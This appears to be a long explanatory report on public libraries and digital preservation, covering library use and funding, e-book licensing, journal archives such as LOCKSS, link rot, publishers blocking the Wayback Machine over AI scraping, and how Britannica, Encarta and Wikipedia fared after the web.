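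Wender is right that a high connection rate does not show that libraries can manage without the discount. The rural library in the example pays $3,600 to be online, and we can't tell from the FCC's figures whether it would stay online at $12,000. One way to find out is to compare libraries on either side of a threshold in the discount table. An urban library's discount jumps from 60% to 80% when the share of qualifying pupils reaches 50%, so on a $12,000 bill a library at 49% pays $4,800 and one at 51% pays $2,400, though they serve very similar places. If the libraries just above the threshold bought no faster service and stayed open no longer than those just below it, the subsidy would be doing less than its defenders say.

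E-Rate also has a funding problem. The telephone revenue that supports the fund fell from $75 billion in 2007 to $35 billion in 2022, as customers moved to services not subject to the charge. The FCC has therefore raised the contribution rate, the share of interstate call revenue that companies owe the fund, from 5.5% in 2000 to 34.4% in 2024. Companies can pass this charge on to their customers. Library groups want Congress to extend it to other communications services.

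### What people have used libraries for

The 1995 and 2003 figures below come from ALA's *Public Libraries in the United States Statistical trends, 1990-2003*. The later ones come from Olson's *Libraries were transforming. Then COVID hit* (2026), for which an AI agent added up the results of the federal library survey.

| | 1995 | 2003 | Highest year | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 982 million | 1.25 billion | 1.6 billion (2009) | 803 million |
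| Loans, including digital | 1.6 billion | 2.0 billion | 2.5 billion (about 2010) | 2.0 billion |
| Sessions on public computers | – | – | 369 million (2010) | 97 million |
| Attendance at events and classes | – | – | 126 million (2019) | 94 million |

Visits to public libraries rose throughout the web's first 14 years and peaked in the recession, when people who had lost their jobs came in to search for work online. The pandemic does not explain all of the decline that followed. Visits per person had already dropped by 24% between 2009 and 2018, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Use of Public Libraries*. Over the same years, smartphones gave most Americans a way to get online without going to a library.

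Use of library computers fell by 74% from its peak. Wi-Fi sessions rose from 125 million in 2014 to 515 million in 2023, according to the publishing consultant Michael Cairns. Many people evidently still want the library's connection but bring their own device. The two counts are not equivalent, though, because a session on a library computer means that somebody sat down to use it, while a phone may join the Wi-Fi as its owner walks past the door.

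Lending has fallen less than visits. The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), the federal agency that runs the survey, counted 4.37 physical loans and 1.68 digital loans per person in 2023, according to an IMLS press release (2025). That is about six in total, down from 6.4 in 1995. Physical lending has fallen by about a third, but e-books and digital audiobooks, which libraries mostly license rather than own, have made up most of the difference. The shift to digital loans has gone furthest in cities, with 1.31 per person in the median city library and 0.74 in the median rural one, according to IMLS's *Public Library Trends Between FY 2018 and FY 2023* (2026).

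Libraries also put on more events, such as story times, coding classes and job training. The number of events rose from 3 million in 2006 to 5.9 million in 2019, fell during the pandemic, and had recovered to 4.6 million by 2023.

Reference questions declined too, though not at once. Library staff answered 278 million in 1995 and 302 million in 2003, when search engines were already widely used. That was 1.1 per person in both years. In 2023, libraries in Indiana answered only 0.31 per person, according to the State of Indiana's *2023 Indiana Summary Data*. One state is a weak basis for a national estimate, and the counts are rough. In Colorado, 57% of libraries estimate the year's total from sample weeks, according to Library Research Service's *Was That a Reference Question?* Still, the decline is not in doubt. *Reference in urban public libraries*, a survey of big-city systems, found that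 most were getting fewer questions, though the vast majority still had a reference desk.

For a simple factual question, such as the population of Peru, a search engine is faster than a librarian, and little is lost by using one. But a librarian could also ask what a person was really trying to find out and suggest a better source than the one they had in mind. Nobody counted how often this happened, so nobody knows how much of that help disappeared. Some of the work changed form, and by 2011 about 81% of libraries helped people apply for government services online and 68% helped them fill in the forms. Reference staff now also teach classes and run events.

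### What library spending achieves

Changes in how much a library is used do not show whether it benefits its town. *The Returns to Public Library Investment* (Gilpin, Karger and Nencka, 2024) examines that question by studying new buildings and major renovations, using data on almost every public library in the United States. The projects date from 2009 to 2018, according to the American Economic Association's *Do investments in public libraries boost student test scores?*. The paper uses an event study, a method related to difference-in-differences. It counts years from each project, so libraries rebuilt in 2011 and 2016 both start at year zero, and then looks for changes in the years that follow.

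Library visits, children's attendance at events and children's borrowing all rose by an average of 5% to 15% after the investment. Reading scores in nearby school districts rose by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations where the project cost at least $200 per pupil. That gain would move a child from the 50th percentile to between the 50.4th and 51.6th.

The effect is small, but it is an average over every pupil in the district, including those who never visited the library. If only one child in five used the new building and the others gained nothing, the users' scores would have risen by 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations. The cost of $200 per pupil comes to $600,000 in a district of 3,000, for a building that will serve children and adults for decades.

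In a 2021 working paper, Gilpin and colleagues studied larger projects, costing at least $1,000 per pupil. They reported bigger increases in use, with visits up 21%, but a similar reading gain of 0.02 standard deviations and no gain in mathematics. House prices did not change, which suggests that residents valued a better library about as much as the taxes that paid for it.

These results concern library buildings, not staff, opening hours or internet access. Towns also choose when to build, and a town investing in its library may be improving other things for children at the same time. The evidence on use is the most convincing, since a renovation is an obvious reason for more people to visit a library. It also shows that visitor numbers depend partly on council spending.

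### Closures in England and the law in Finland

The United States has had about 17,000 public library buildings and bookmobiles for more than two decades, even as visits halved. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the BBC counted 343 library closures between 2010 and 2016, and found that councils had handed another 174 libraries to community groups. UK libraries also lost about 8,000 jobs, a quarter of the total.

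Central government cut its funding for English councils by about half in real terms between 2010 and 2018, according to the National Audit Office. Councils also had to pay for the care of elderly people and children at risk, which the law makes very hard to refuse. Libraries were easier to cut. The Public Libraries and Museums Act 1964 requires councils to provide a "comprehensive and efficient" service, but it sets no minimum number of branches, staff or opening hours, and ministers have rarely stepped in.

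Finland's Public Libraries Act of 2016 is more specific. It makes each municipality responsible for a library service, keeps borrowing free, and requires enough staff with professional training. The state also helps municipalities pay for the service. The Act does not require municipalities to keep every branch open, and Finnish municipalities have closed branches too, especially after the recession of the 1990s. Steadier local budgets may have helped Finland's libraries as much as the Act has, and comparing two countries cannot separate these causes.

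The internet alone cannot explain the British closures, because smartphones spread through Britain, Finland and the United States at about the same time. England differed in the size and timing of its cuts. Many American libraries are also partly protected from such cuts, because a dedicated local tax pays for them and they do not compete with social care for funding each year.

The internet probably influenced what councils chose to cut. A council that had to save money could point to falling visits and argue that people now found information online. That argument is partly circular, since shorter hours and neglected buildings drive visitors away, just as the American renovations brought them in. Comparing English councils with deep cuts to those with shallow ones would show how much of the decline in use came from the cuts.

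### The federal library agency in court

The Institute of Museum and Library Services is the main source of federal money for American libraries, with a budget of about $267 million a year, or less than a dollar per American. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to shrink to the minimum the law requires. His administration put 85% of its staff on leave, dissolved its board and cut back its grants, according to Publishers Weekly.

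Attorneys general from 21 states sued in April. In May a federal judge in Rhode Island, John McConnell, blocked the cuts while the case went on. On 21 November he struck them down and permanently barred the administration from trying again. The agency restored its grants in December. The administration appealed in January 2026, Publishers Weekly (2026) reported, but withdrew the appeal in April, according to ALA's *Trump administration withdraws appeal, securing historic victory for libraries and IMLS* (2026). The ALA and a public employees' union settled their own case the same week.

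The ruling limits the president but not Congress, so libraries could still lose federal money, as public broadcasters did after winning in court. Trump has asked Congress for almost no funding for IMLS in 2027. So far Congress has treated libraries better than broadcasters. It raised library funding slightly for 2026, and a House committee has approved a bill that would keep the agency's budget flat in 2027, according to American Libraries' *What the Election Results Mean for Libraries* (2026). Neither chamber has passed the bill, and the temporary budget runs out on 11 December.

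Few local libraries would close if federal funding stopped, because it is such a small share of their income. State libraries, which run services that small towns share, would lose much more. IMLS grants make up about 30% of the Kansas State Library's budget, according to *Kansas librarians tell their story* (Nomer, 2026). Closing IMLS would also put at risk the annual survey that produces most national figures on library use.

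### What libraries do about AI

By 2011 about 93% of libraries offered training in using the internet, and many now run classes on how to use chatbots and check what they produce. Libraries' own use of AI is harder to measure. In a 2025 survey of more than 2,000 librarians around the world by Clarivate, a company that sells library software, about two-thirds said their libraries were exploring or using AI tools. Most respondents worked at universities, and "exploring" can mean a single trial, so the survey is a poor guide to AI use in town libraries.

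Some librarians have objected to AI-generated e-books in their collections. In 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that Hoopla, a digital lending service, was offering such books alongside ordinary ones. Hoopla selects the catalogue and libraries pay for each loan, so a library paid even when a reader borrowed a worthless book by mistake. After the complaints, Hoopla promised stricter selection.

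Chatbots have probably not caused most of the fall in reference questions. Indiana's libraries answered almost exactly as many in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, as in 2022. But visits rose by 16%, so people asked fewer questions per visit.

Chatbots also create new work for librarians. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Scientific American in 2025 that about 15% of the reference questions her library received by email came from chatbots, including requests for documents that do not exist. These requests take longer than ordinary questions because a librarian who cannot find a record has to work out whether the library has lost it, catalogued it under another name or never had it.

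## Who keeps a copy of e-books, electronic journals and web pages

For most of the twentieth century, keeping a copy of a printed book took little planning because hundreds of libraries bought the same title. If one lost its copy in a fire, the others still had theirs. In the United States, the first-sale doctrine protected this arrangement. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1908, after a publisher tried to fix a novel's resale price by printing a notice inside the book.

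The first-sale doctrine does not cover sending digital files, because sending one makes a new copy. In 2018 a federal appeals court in New York confirmed this in a case about ReDigi, a marketplace for second-hand music files. ReDigi deleted the seller's file as it sent it to the buyer, but the court still counted the transfer as unauthorised copying.

Publishers can set conditions on an e-book that they cannot attach to a printed one. A licence can expire, limit the number of loans or forbid the library to pass the file to anyone else. Congress gave libraries some copying rights, for instance to replace a damaged book, but a contract can take these away. Klosek writes in *Protecting library rights* that nothing prevents this, and suggests that Congress revisit a 2002 bill by Representative Zoe Lofgren. That bill would have made such terms unenforceable when the buyer had no chance to negotiate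 them.

### What an e-book costs a library

Each large publisher set its own terms for library e-books. Since 2011 HarperCollins has sold licences that expire after 26 loans, which is about a year of back-to-back two-week loans. Librarians in Oklahoma responded with a video of printed HarperCollins books that had been lent far more often and were still fit to lend. In 2018 Penguin Random House replaced its permanent licences with two-year ones costing up to $55 for an adult title, and Hachette made a similar change in 2019. Macmillan charged $60 for two years or 52 loans, whichever came first. In November 2019 it began limiting each library system to one copy of a new e-book for the first eight weeks. Some libraries stopped buying from Macmillan, which dropped the limit in March 2020.

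Suppose a library wants to offer a novel for ten years. Readers borrow it 30 times in the first two years and ten times in each two-year period after that, for a total of 70 loans. A printed copy costs $18 and lasts about 50 loans, so the library needs two. The two-year licence costs $55, and a 26-loan licence costs $25. The prices and loans are invented, apart from the $55.

| | Bought over ten years | Total cost | Cost per loan | Left at the end |
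|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed book | 2 copies | $36 | $0.51 | A usable copy |
| Two-year licence | 5 licences | $275 | $3.93 | Nothing |
| 26-loan licence | 3 licences | $75 | $1.07 | 8 loans |

The comparison leaves out the work of shelving, checking out and mending a printed book. If that costs $1.50 a loan, the printed book comes to about $2 a loan and the 26-loan licence is cheaper. The two-year licence is also competitive while the novel is popular, at $1.83 a loan. After that the library pays $55 for every ten loans, or $5.50 each, and has a good reason not to renew it. Time limits therefore raise the cost per loan most for older books that few people borrow, the same books that libraries have traditionally kept after shops stopped selling them.

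Most novels that libraries license also exist in print, so the text is seldom in danger. Works published only as e-books are at more risk because the library never holds a file to preserve. A few publishers sell files outright. In 2024 the Digital Public Library of America, a non-profit that works with libraries nationwide, agreed with a distributor for small presses that libraries could own the e-books they bought. The largest trade publishers were not part of the agreement.

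### Scanned books, state laws and a European ruling

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, scanned printed books and lent the scans without a licence, allowing one borrower at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library held in storage. Supporters call this controlled digital lending and see it as first sale in another form, since each copy still has only one reader at a time. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed libraries, the Archive lifted the limit for about 12 weeks. Hachette, HarperCollins, Penguin Random House and Wiley sued in June over 127 books, and also challenged lending under the one-reader limit.

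A federal judge ruled for the publishers in 2023, and the appeals court in New York upheld the decision in September 2024. The outcome depended on fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. The appeals judges held that the scans served the same purpose as the originals, reproduced whole books and competed with the e-book licences that publishers sell to libraries.

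The court agreed with the Internet Archive that its lending was not commercial, but still ruled against it. The Archive's experts had compared sales figures and found no sign of harm. The publishers offered no such data, yet the court accepted their reasoning that free scans would replace paid licences. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because a harm that large ought to be measurable, though the publishers' inference is a natural one when the two products are nearly identical. The Archive did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and it has withdrawn more than 500,000 books from lending. The order covers only titles that the publishers also offer as e-books, so the Archive can still lend scans of many books that nobody sells in digital form.

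State legislatures tried to improve the licences instead. A 2021 Maryland law required any publisher selling an e-book to the public to offer it to libraries on reasonable terms. The Association of American Publishers sued, and in 2022 a federal judge struck the law down because federal copyright law lets authors and publishers decide whether to license their work. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had vetoed a similar bill in December 2021 for much the same reason.

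Connecticut's 2025 law bars libraries from signing e-book contracts that limit both the time and the number of loans. A state has more freedom to decide what its own libraries may buy than to tell publishers what they must sell, so the law may survive where Maryland's did not. But a small state that refuses common terms may end up without the books. Connecticut's legislators made the ban conditional on other states with a combined population of at least 7 million passing similar laws.

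European law on lending is more favorable to libraries, but publishers still control the supply. In November 2016, in a case brought by the Dutch public library association, the European Court of Justice ruled that a library may lend an e-book on the same legal footing as a printed one, provided that only one person borrows the copy at a time, the file stops working when the loan ends, the author receives payment, and the copy comes from a lawful source. The court did not oblige publishers to sell files to libraries, and Dutch libraries still rely on agreements with publishers for most e-books. In 2019 the same court held that buyers may not resell e-books as they can printed ones.

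### How libraries keep electronic journals

Libraries faced this problem earlier with academic journals. A library that cancelled a printed journal kept the back issues it had paid for, but one that cancels an electronic subscription can lose access to them. It can also lose access if the publisher goes bankrupt or its server fails. Research libraries could not accept this. They had more influence over journal publishers than public libraries have over trade publishers, because they are the main buyers of journals and researchers at their institutions write, edit and review the articles.

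Stanford University's library started LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") in 1999 to recreate the safety of having many printed copies. Each participating library runs a computer that collects the journals the library subscribes to. A publisher gives permission by posting a short statement on its website, and the computer checks for that statement before copying anything.

The computers then check one another's copies. One computer invites a random sample of others to vote on, say, the 2004 volume of a journal, and sends them a random number. Each of them combines that number with its own copy of the volume and calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if even one character of the input changes. Because the random number is new each time, a computer cannot reuse an old answer, and has to have the file. The computer that called the vote compares the replies with its own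 result:

- If nearly all of them match, it leaves its copy alone.
- If nearly all of them differ, it assumes that its copy is damaged and fetches a new one from the publisher or from another library.
- If the vote is split, it alerts the staff, because a split may mean that somebody is tampering with the copies.

A computer sends a repair only to a library that has shown in earlier votes that it held the same material, so nobody can use the system to obtain journals without paying. Votes on each volume are months apart. *Preserving Peer Replicas by Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* (2003) describes the method, which the designers made slow on purpose so that an attacker could not corrupt many copies before somebody noticed.

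Regular repair matters more than a large number of copies. Suppose three libraries each have a 1% chance every year of damaging their copy of a journal. If nobody checks, each copy has a 39% chance of damage within 50 years, and the chance that all three are damaged is about 6%. If the libraries compare and repair their copies every year, they lose the journal only if all three copies are damaged in the same year, and the chance of that over 50 years is about 1 in 20,000. Real failures are less independent, because one software fault could damage every copy at once.

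CLOCKSS ("controlled LOCKSS") is one of two other systems that keep their copies closed to readers until something goes wrong. It runs the LOCKSS software at about a dozen libraries around the world, and publishers and libraries govern it together. If a publisher closes, drops a title, stops offering back issues or suffers a lasting technical failure, CLOCKSS puts the journal online, free for everyone. One of the first titles it released, in 2008, was *Graft*, a journal on organ transplants that SAGE had discontinued.

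A non-profit group linked to the journal library JSTOR launched Portico in 2005. Portico takes files directly from publishers and converts them to a standard format, and its staff convert them again as formats become obsolete. When a title is no longer available elsewhere, Portico opens it to paying member libraries. Publishers can also let Portico serve libraries that have cancelled their subscriptions.

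Publishers agreed to this partly because the archives do not compete with them. A dark archive, which readers cannot use in normal times, takes no sales from a working journal, and it helps the publisher reassure customers who are thinking of giving up print. The Internet Archive, by contrast, made its scanned books available while publishers were selling the same titles.

### Journals that vanished

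Many journals never joined any of these systems. In *Open is not forever* (2021), Laakso, Matthias and Jahn looked for open-access journals, which anyone can read free of charge, that had disappeared from the web. They compared old journal lists with what was still online and used the Internet Archive's saved pages to date the disappearances. They found 174 journals, from every major field and region, that had vanished between 2000 and 2019 without a comprehensive archived copy. Several hundred more had stopped publishing but were still online, and these could also disappear once somebody stops paying for the website.

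The law rarely prevented anyone from archiving these journals. Many were run by a university department or a scholarly society, and an open licence often let anyone copy the articles. But when a journal has no subscribers, no library worries about losing something it paid for, and a volunteer editor may not know about archives or have the money to join one.

A larger study, *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved* (Eve, 2024), suggests that the gap goes well beyond these titles. Eve searched the main archives for a sample of about 7.4 million works that have a DOI, a permanent identifier for scholarly publications. About 58% were in at least one archive, and 28%, more than 2 million, were in none. He excluded the rest, for instance because they were too recent or were not journal articles. Of the works he could assess, almost a third were in none of these archives. Fewer than 1%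 of the publishers in the study had put most of their work into three or more archives.

A work that Eve could not find may still be safe in a national library or on a university server that he did not search, and nearly all of the 2 million were still available from their publishers. But a DOI only directs a browser to where the publisher last put the article, so it is no protection if the file is lost.

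### How fast web pages disappear

Ordinary web pages are far more likely to be lost than journals. In October 2023, Pew Research Center tried to open a sample of almost a million pages that had existed at some time between 2013 and 2023 (*When Online Content Disappears*, 2024). A quarter no longer worked, including 38% of those from 2013. In most cases the website was still running and only the page was missing. Pew also found at least one dead link on 23% of news pages.

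Link rot, in which linked pages disappear over time, damages the records of careful institutions too. Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton (2021), in *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, tested more than 2 million links in New York Times articles. Of the links to specific pages rather than a site's front page, 25% were dead, including 6% of those in articles from 2018 and 72% of those in articles from 1998. Other links still worked but led to changed text, which is harder for a reader to spot.

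The main defence is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, which dates from 1996 and passed 1 trillion pages in October 2025. Anyone can enter an address and see how the page looked on the dates when the Archive's crawlers, programs that visit and copy pages, saved it. According to an Internet Archive help page, the collection held about 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's study. Of every 100 pages studied, about 25 had disappeared, and the Archive had saved roughly four of those. The share is low partly because Pew's sample included very obscure pages. Pages that people cite are more likely to survive, because anyone can ask the Wayback Machine to save a page and Wikipedia's editors routinely do. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

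Newsrooms as well as historians use preserved news pages. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a news desert north of New York City, relies on old stories from local outlets that have closed. A senior researcher at the New York Times told Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, that the service held Times material the paper could not find in its own archives. An outside copy also shows when a publisher has altered a story. Publishers can archive their own work, but a third party's version is harder to tamper with (Fortune, 2026).

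### Legal deposit for the web

Some countries make their national libraries responsible for keeping copies. Legal deposit, which requires publishers to give copies to designated libraries, began with printed books, and several governments have extended it to the web. Denmark did so in 2005. In the United Kingdom, regulations from 2013 allow six libraries, led by the British Library, to copy British websites without asking each owner for permission.

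The law also determines what a library does when a website tries to exclude its crawler. Websites use a text file called robots.txt to list the crawlers that should stay out, but obeying it is voluntary. Denmark's web archive ignores it because many of the sites that use it, including news sites, are ones the library most needs to collect.

In exchange, libraries restrict who may see the copies. British readers have to go to one of the six libraries, and only one person in each may look at a given page at a time. The Danish archive is open only to researchers. Neither a public library nor someone at home can use these collections to repair a dead link. A cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023 also made the UK Web Archive unavailable for many months.

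The United States has no equivalent. The Library of Congress can ask for copies of published works, but when Valancourt Books, a small press in Virginia, refused to hand over its books, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that demanding them without payment was an unconstitutional taking of property. The Library archives selected websites, generally after notifying the owners or asking their permission. Most of the American web depends for its preservation on the Internet Archive, which has no statutory mandate and relies on fair use and the tolerance of website owners.

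### Publishers that block the Wayback Machine

That tolerance has weakened since AI companies began collecting web pages to train their models. Publishers fear that a company they have blocked could take the same articles from the Archive. According to BGR's *The Internet's Historical Archives Are In Danger, And AI Is To Blame*, Reddit limited the Archive to its home page in August 2025, saying that AI companies had been taking its users' posts through the Wayback Machine. News publishers then restricted the Archive too.

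| Organisation | When | What it did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | August 2025 | Allowed only its home page | AI companies had used the Archive to get round its rules |
| USA Today Co. | 2025 | Listed the Archive's crawlers in robots.txt on its sites | Fear of AI scraping |
| The New York Times | End of 2025 | Listed a crawler in robots.txt and also refuses its requests | The Archive gives AI companies access without permission |
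| The Guardian | By January 2026 | Had its articles removed from the Archive's search interfaces | AI companies could extract structured data |
| Financial Times | By January 2026 | Blocks all bots from paywalled articles | Protecting paid content |
| The Atlantic | By April 2026 | Blocks the Wayback Machine | Articles would reach large and small AI developers |

The Times uses robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore, and what it calls "hard blocking", in which the server refuses to send the page, so the crawler cannot copy it. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes a Times spokesperson who objected to "unfettered access to Times content" through the Wayback Machine. The Guardian's restrictions are milder. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), it still lets the crawler in but keeps articles out of the Wayback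 Machine's public pages and the Archive's API, through which programs request data in bulk. Its topic pages and regional home pages remain visible.

Robert Hahn of the Guardian was mainly worried about AI companies using the Internet Archive's API, which he called "an obvious place to plug their own machines into". He thought the Wayback Machine itself was less risky because its data is less orderly, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

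Deck and Tameez (2026) checked news sites' robots.txt files for *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, an article in Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry. They found 382 sites that shut out at least one of the Archive's crawlers. Of these, 342 were local and 93% were American. Five of the seven largest local newspaper owners had sites on the list, including McClatchy and Alden's two newspaper companies, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. In January, Deck and Tameez had counted 241 sites, about 80% of which belonged to USA Today Co.

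The rise from 241 to 382 probably overstates how many publishers changed their policy in those months, because in May the reporters checked more sites and searched for more crawler names. They also counted a name that the Archive says it does not use, since publishers who list it evidently mean to block the Archive. Similarly, the WIRED article reports that 23 major news sites block a crawler called ia_archiverbot, which Graham says the Wayback Machine does not use. These figures are a good guide to what publishers want, but a weaker guide to how many articles the Archive has lost.

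Publishers have little direct evidence that AI companies take their articles from the Wayback Machine. None confirmed a case to Deck and Tameez, and many said they were acting as a precaution. The Internet Archive's help page calls their concerns "unfounded", which goes too far, because some archived pages have reached AI developers. Reddit said it had seen its content taken this way. In 2023 the Washington Post analysed a large collection of web text that Google had assembled for training language models, and the Wayback Machine ranked 187th among some 15 million sources. Since then the Archive has limited bulk downloads and watched for new patterns of scraping, and its terms allow use only for scholarship and research.

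Blocking the Internet Archive probably does little to keep articles out of AI models. A developer willing to ignore a publisher's wishes can copy the live site with a disguised crawler or find the text in other collections. The harm to the historical record is clearer. Large national papers keep their own archives, but many local papers are closing, and a closed paper's website may go offline when nobody pays the bill. If the paper had blocked the Archive, stories from its last months or years might not survive outside the company. The chains that block the Archive on hundreds of local sites also own many of the papers most at risk of cuts.

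Publishers still have understandable reasons to block the Archive's crawlers. Alden's companies and the Times are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and they gain nothing directly from the Archive's copies. According to a Nieman Lab newsletter, J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, said of the blocks, "This absolutely sucks. It's also rational." More than 200 journalists have signed a petition in support of the Wayback Machine, but journalists seldom decide their employers' policy on crawlers.

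### Proposed remedies

New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 5 June 2026. It would require any crawler on a news site to disclose its identity, its owner and every possible use of the content by its operator. Operators who hide this information and harm a news site could pay up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg 2026, *Web Scraping Digest*). Publishers could also obtain subpoenas to identify a crawler's operator without first filing a lawsuit. Governor Hochul had not signed the bill by 13 October. A broader federal bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, reached the House of Representatives in July.

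Publishers support the bill because bots that disguise themselves get past their blocks and overload their servers. The News/Media Alliance, their trade association, says local papers and broadcasters receive millions of bot visits a day. The Internet Archive (2026) agrees that this is a real problem, which it and Wikipedia also face, but has asked Hochul to veto the bill. The bill has no express exemption for non-profits, and the Archive fears that websites will use the disclosures to shut out archivists, researchers and journalists.

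Identifying its crawlers would be a small burden for the Archive, since publishers already know them well enough to block them by name. Listing every use of its copies would be harder, because a library cannot know what a reader will do with a page in 30 years. The bill also does not address the publishers' original fear, because it covers only crawlers that visit news sites. A company that took the same articles from the Wayback Machine would not need to disclose anything.

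A website can use a robots.txt file to give instructions to named crawlers, but not to specify what anyone may do with the copies they make. Nor do the instructions stay with a page once it is in the Internet Archive. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a vocabulary that would let a site state its wishes about AI. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) is a draft of it. With this vocabulary, a site could refuse AI training without turning every crawler away.

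*AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (Zehta, 2026), written for Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, proposed public-interest exceptions to the preferences that websites set for the use of their pages. Organisations could use a site's pages for public archiving whatever its preferences, as long as they kept those preferences attached to the copies. An article that the Guardian had marked as closed to AI training would carry the same mark in the Wayback Machine.

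The proposal was an individual submission with no official standing and was due to expire on 24 October 2026 unless renewed. Even if the IETF adopted it, a company that ignores robots.txt could ignore the mark too. Some defenders of open access dislike the whole approach. Tori Noble argues on Techdirt that companies are trying to build their business models into the internet's standards.

### Permission and a shared system

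Preservation worked best where libraries had both permission to keep copies and a shared system for looking after them.

| Material | Permission to keep a copy | Shared system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals in LOCKSS, CLOCKSS or Portico | Yes, from the publisher | Yes | Readers keep access when a title closes |
| Small open-access journals | Often, through an open licence | Often none | 174 vanished by 2019 |
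| Licensed trade e-books | Usually none | None | The library's copy ends with the licence |
| Danish and British websites | Yes, by law | Yes, in national libraries | Copies survive, but few people can see them |
| American websites | Uncertain | Mostly one organisation | A huge collection with growing gaps |

Libraries had permission to copy the open-access journals that vanished, but no system for preserving them. The Wayback Machine is a large system for preserving web pages, but a publisher can withdraw its permission by editing a text file. Where libraries had both permission and a system, they could share the cost, compare copies and plan for a publisher's failure.

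But the journal archives may owe their success as much to money as to their design. Subscription publishers and research libraries could pay the fees, and the publishers most willing to join were often large and stable, so their journals were less likely to vanish anyway. CLOCKSS has released only a few dozen titles, and none of the largest publishers has failed. The journals that vanished are evidence of what happens without an archive, but they were also poorer and less well staffed than the journals that joined one.

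The Guardian lets the Archive collect articles that the public cannot see, an arrangement similar to the dark archives that journal publishers accepted. A version for local news could keep each paper's stories closed while the paper was publishing and release them if it shut down. That would meet most of the publishers' objections about AI while they were still selling their stories. But papers that are cutting reporters are unlikely to pay for it, so libraries, foundations or governments would have to.

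## Encyclopedias after the web: Britannica, Wikipedia and Norway's national encyclopedia

Libraries and families still own many printed encyclopedias, so old editions are easy to preserve. Keeping an encyclopedia up to date is harder, because somebody has to keep correcting the articles. Encyclopaedia Britannica paid for that work by selling books to households. Wikipedia relies on volunteers, and Norway's universities took over the national encyclopedia when its publisher gave it up.

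### Britannica and Encarta

Britannica's sales force made it hard for the company to compete with a cheap disc. Philip Evans and Thomas Wurster, consultants who wrote about the company in the 1990s, estimated that a set cost $200 to $300 to print, bind and deliver, and that the salesperson earned $500 to $600 on each one. On a $1,500 set, that left roughly $700 for editors, overheads and profit. A disc cost only about $1.50 to make, but at Encarta's price of $49.95, a salesperson would have had to sell about 11 discs, and keep all the money, to earn as much as from one set.

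Britannica published one of the first multimedia encyclopedias, Compton's, on disc in 1989, but sold that business in 1993. When the company put Britannica itself on disc in 1994, it gave the disc to people who bought the printed set and charged everyone else about $1,000, which protected the sales force. Microsoft had meanwhile built Encarta on text from Funk & Wagnalls, a cheap encyclopedia sold in American supermarkets, and new computers often came with a free copy. Evans and Wurster thought Britannica's real competitor was the computer, which parents now bought for their children instead of a set of books. The financier Jacob Safra bought Britannica in 1996 and ended door-to-door sales that year.

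Britannica's free website of 1999 earned too little from advertising, and in 2001 the company went back to charging for most articles. In 2012 it announced that it would stop printing. The New York Times reported that it had printed 12,000 sets of its last edition, dated 2010, and sold about 8,000. By then printed sets brought in less than 1% of revenue. About 85% came from teaching materials, and the rest came mainly from about half a million households that subscribed to the website.

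Britannica is still in business. It owns the Merriam-Webster dictionaries and offers much of the encyclopedia free, with advertisements. The whole company once relied on household sales of the encyclopedia, but its school products now probably help pay for the encyclopedia.

Encarta had no presses and no sales force, yet it closed before the printed Britannica did. Microsoft announced the closure in March 2009 and shut most of the websites that October. The research firm Hitwise found that Wikipedia was then receiving 97% of American visits to online encyclopedias, and Encarta about 1%. Encarta's fullest version had some 62,000 articles, while the English Wikipedia had about 2.8 million. Since 2005 Microsoft had let readers suggest corrections, but its staff had to check each one, which limited how fast the encyclopedia could grow. Microsoft did not have to pay for paper, but it still had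 to pay for writing and editing, and readers could get something similar for free.

### How Wikipedia works without paid editors

Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a side project of Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia whose articles had to pass a seven-stage expert review. Nupedia approved 21 articles in its first year. Wikipedia let anyone publish without approval and had about 18,000 articles after a year.

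Volunteers check Wikipedia's articles, mostly after publication, and follow three rules. An article must present the views found in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence, which Wikipedians call a neutral point of view. Any claim that somebody might challenge needs a published source. Editors may not add their own research. Under these rules, editors argue about what the sources contain, so strangers can settle an argument without proving their qualifications. The software keeps every version of an article, so anyone can undo a bad edit with a click, and each article has a talk page where editors discuss it.

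The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse tested these rules when he tried to correct the article on the Haymarket affair. In 1886 somebody threw a bomb at police during a labour rally in Chicago, and a court convicted eight anarchists. According to the article, the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting them with the bombing. Messer-Kruse had studied the trial records and knew that the prosecution had called more than a hundred witnesses, so in 2009 he deleted the sentence.

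Another editor restored it within minutes and asked for a source. Messer-Kruse cited the trial records, but Wikipedia prefers secondary sources, such as books by historians, because interpreting original documents comes close to original research. He then cited his own published work. Editors replied that nearly all other historians disagreed with him, and that the neutrality rule barred them from giving a minority view undue weight. He waited until his book on the trial came out in 2011 to try again, but an editor reversed that change too. He described the dispute in the Chronicle of Higher Education in February 2012. The essay drew other editors to the talk page, and they rewrote the passage to include his findings.

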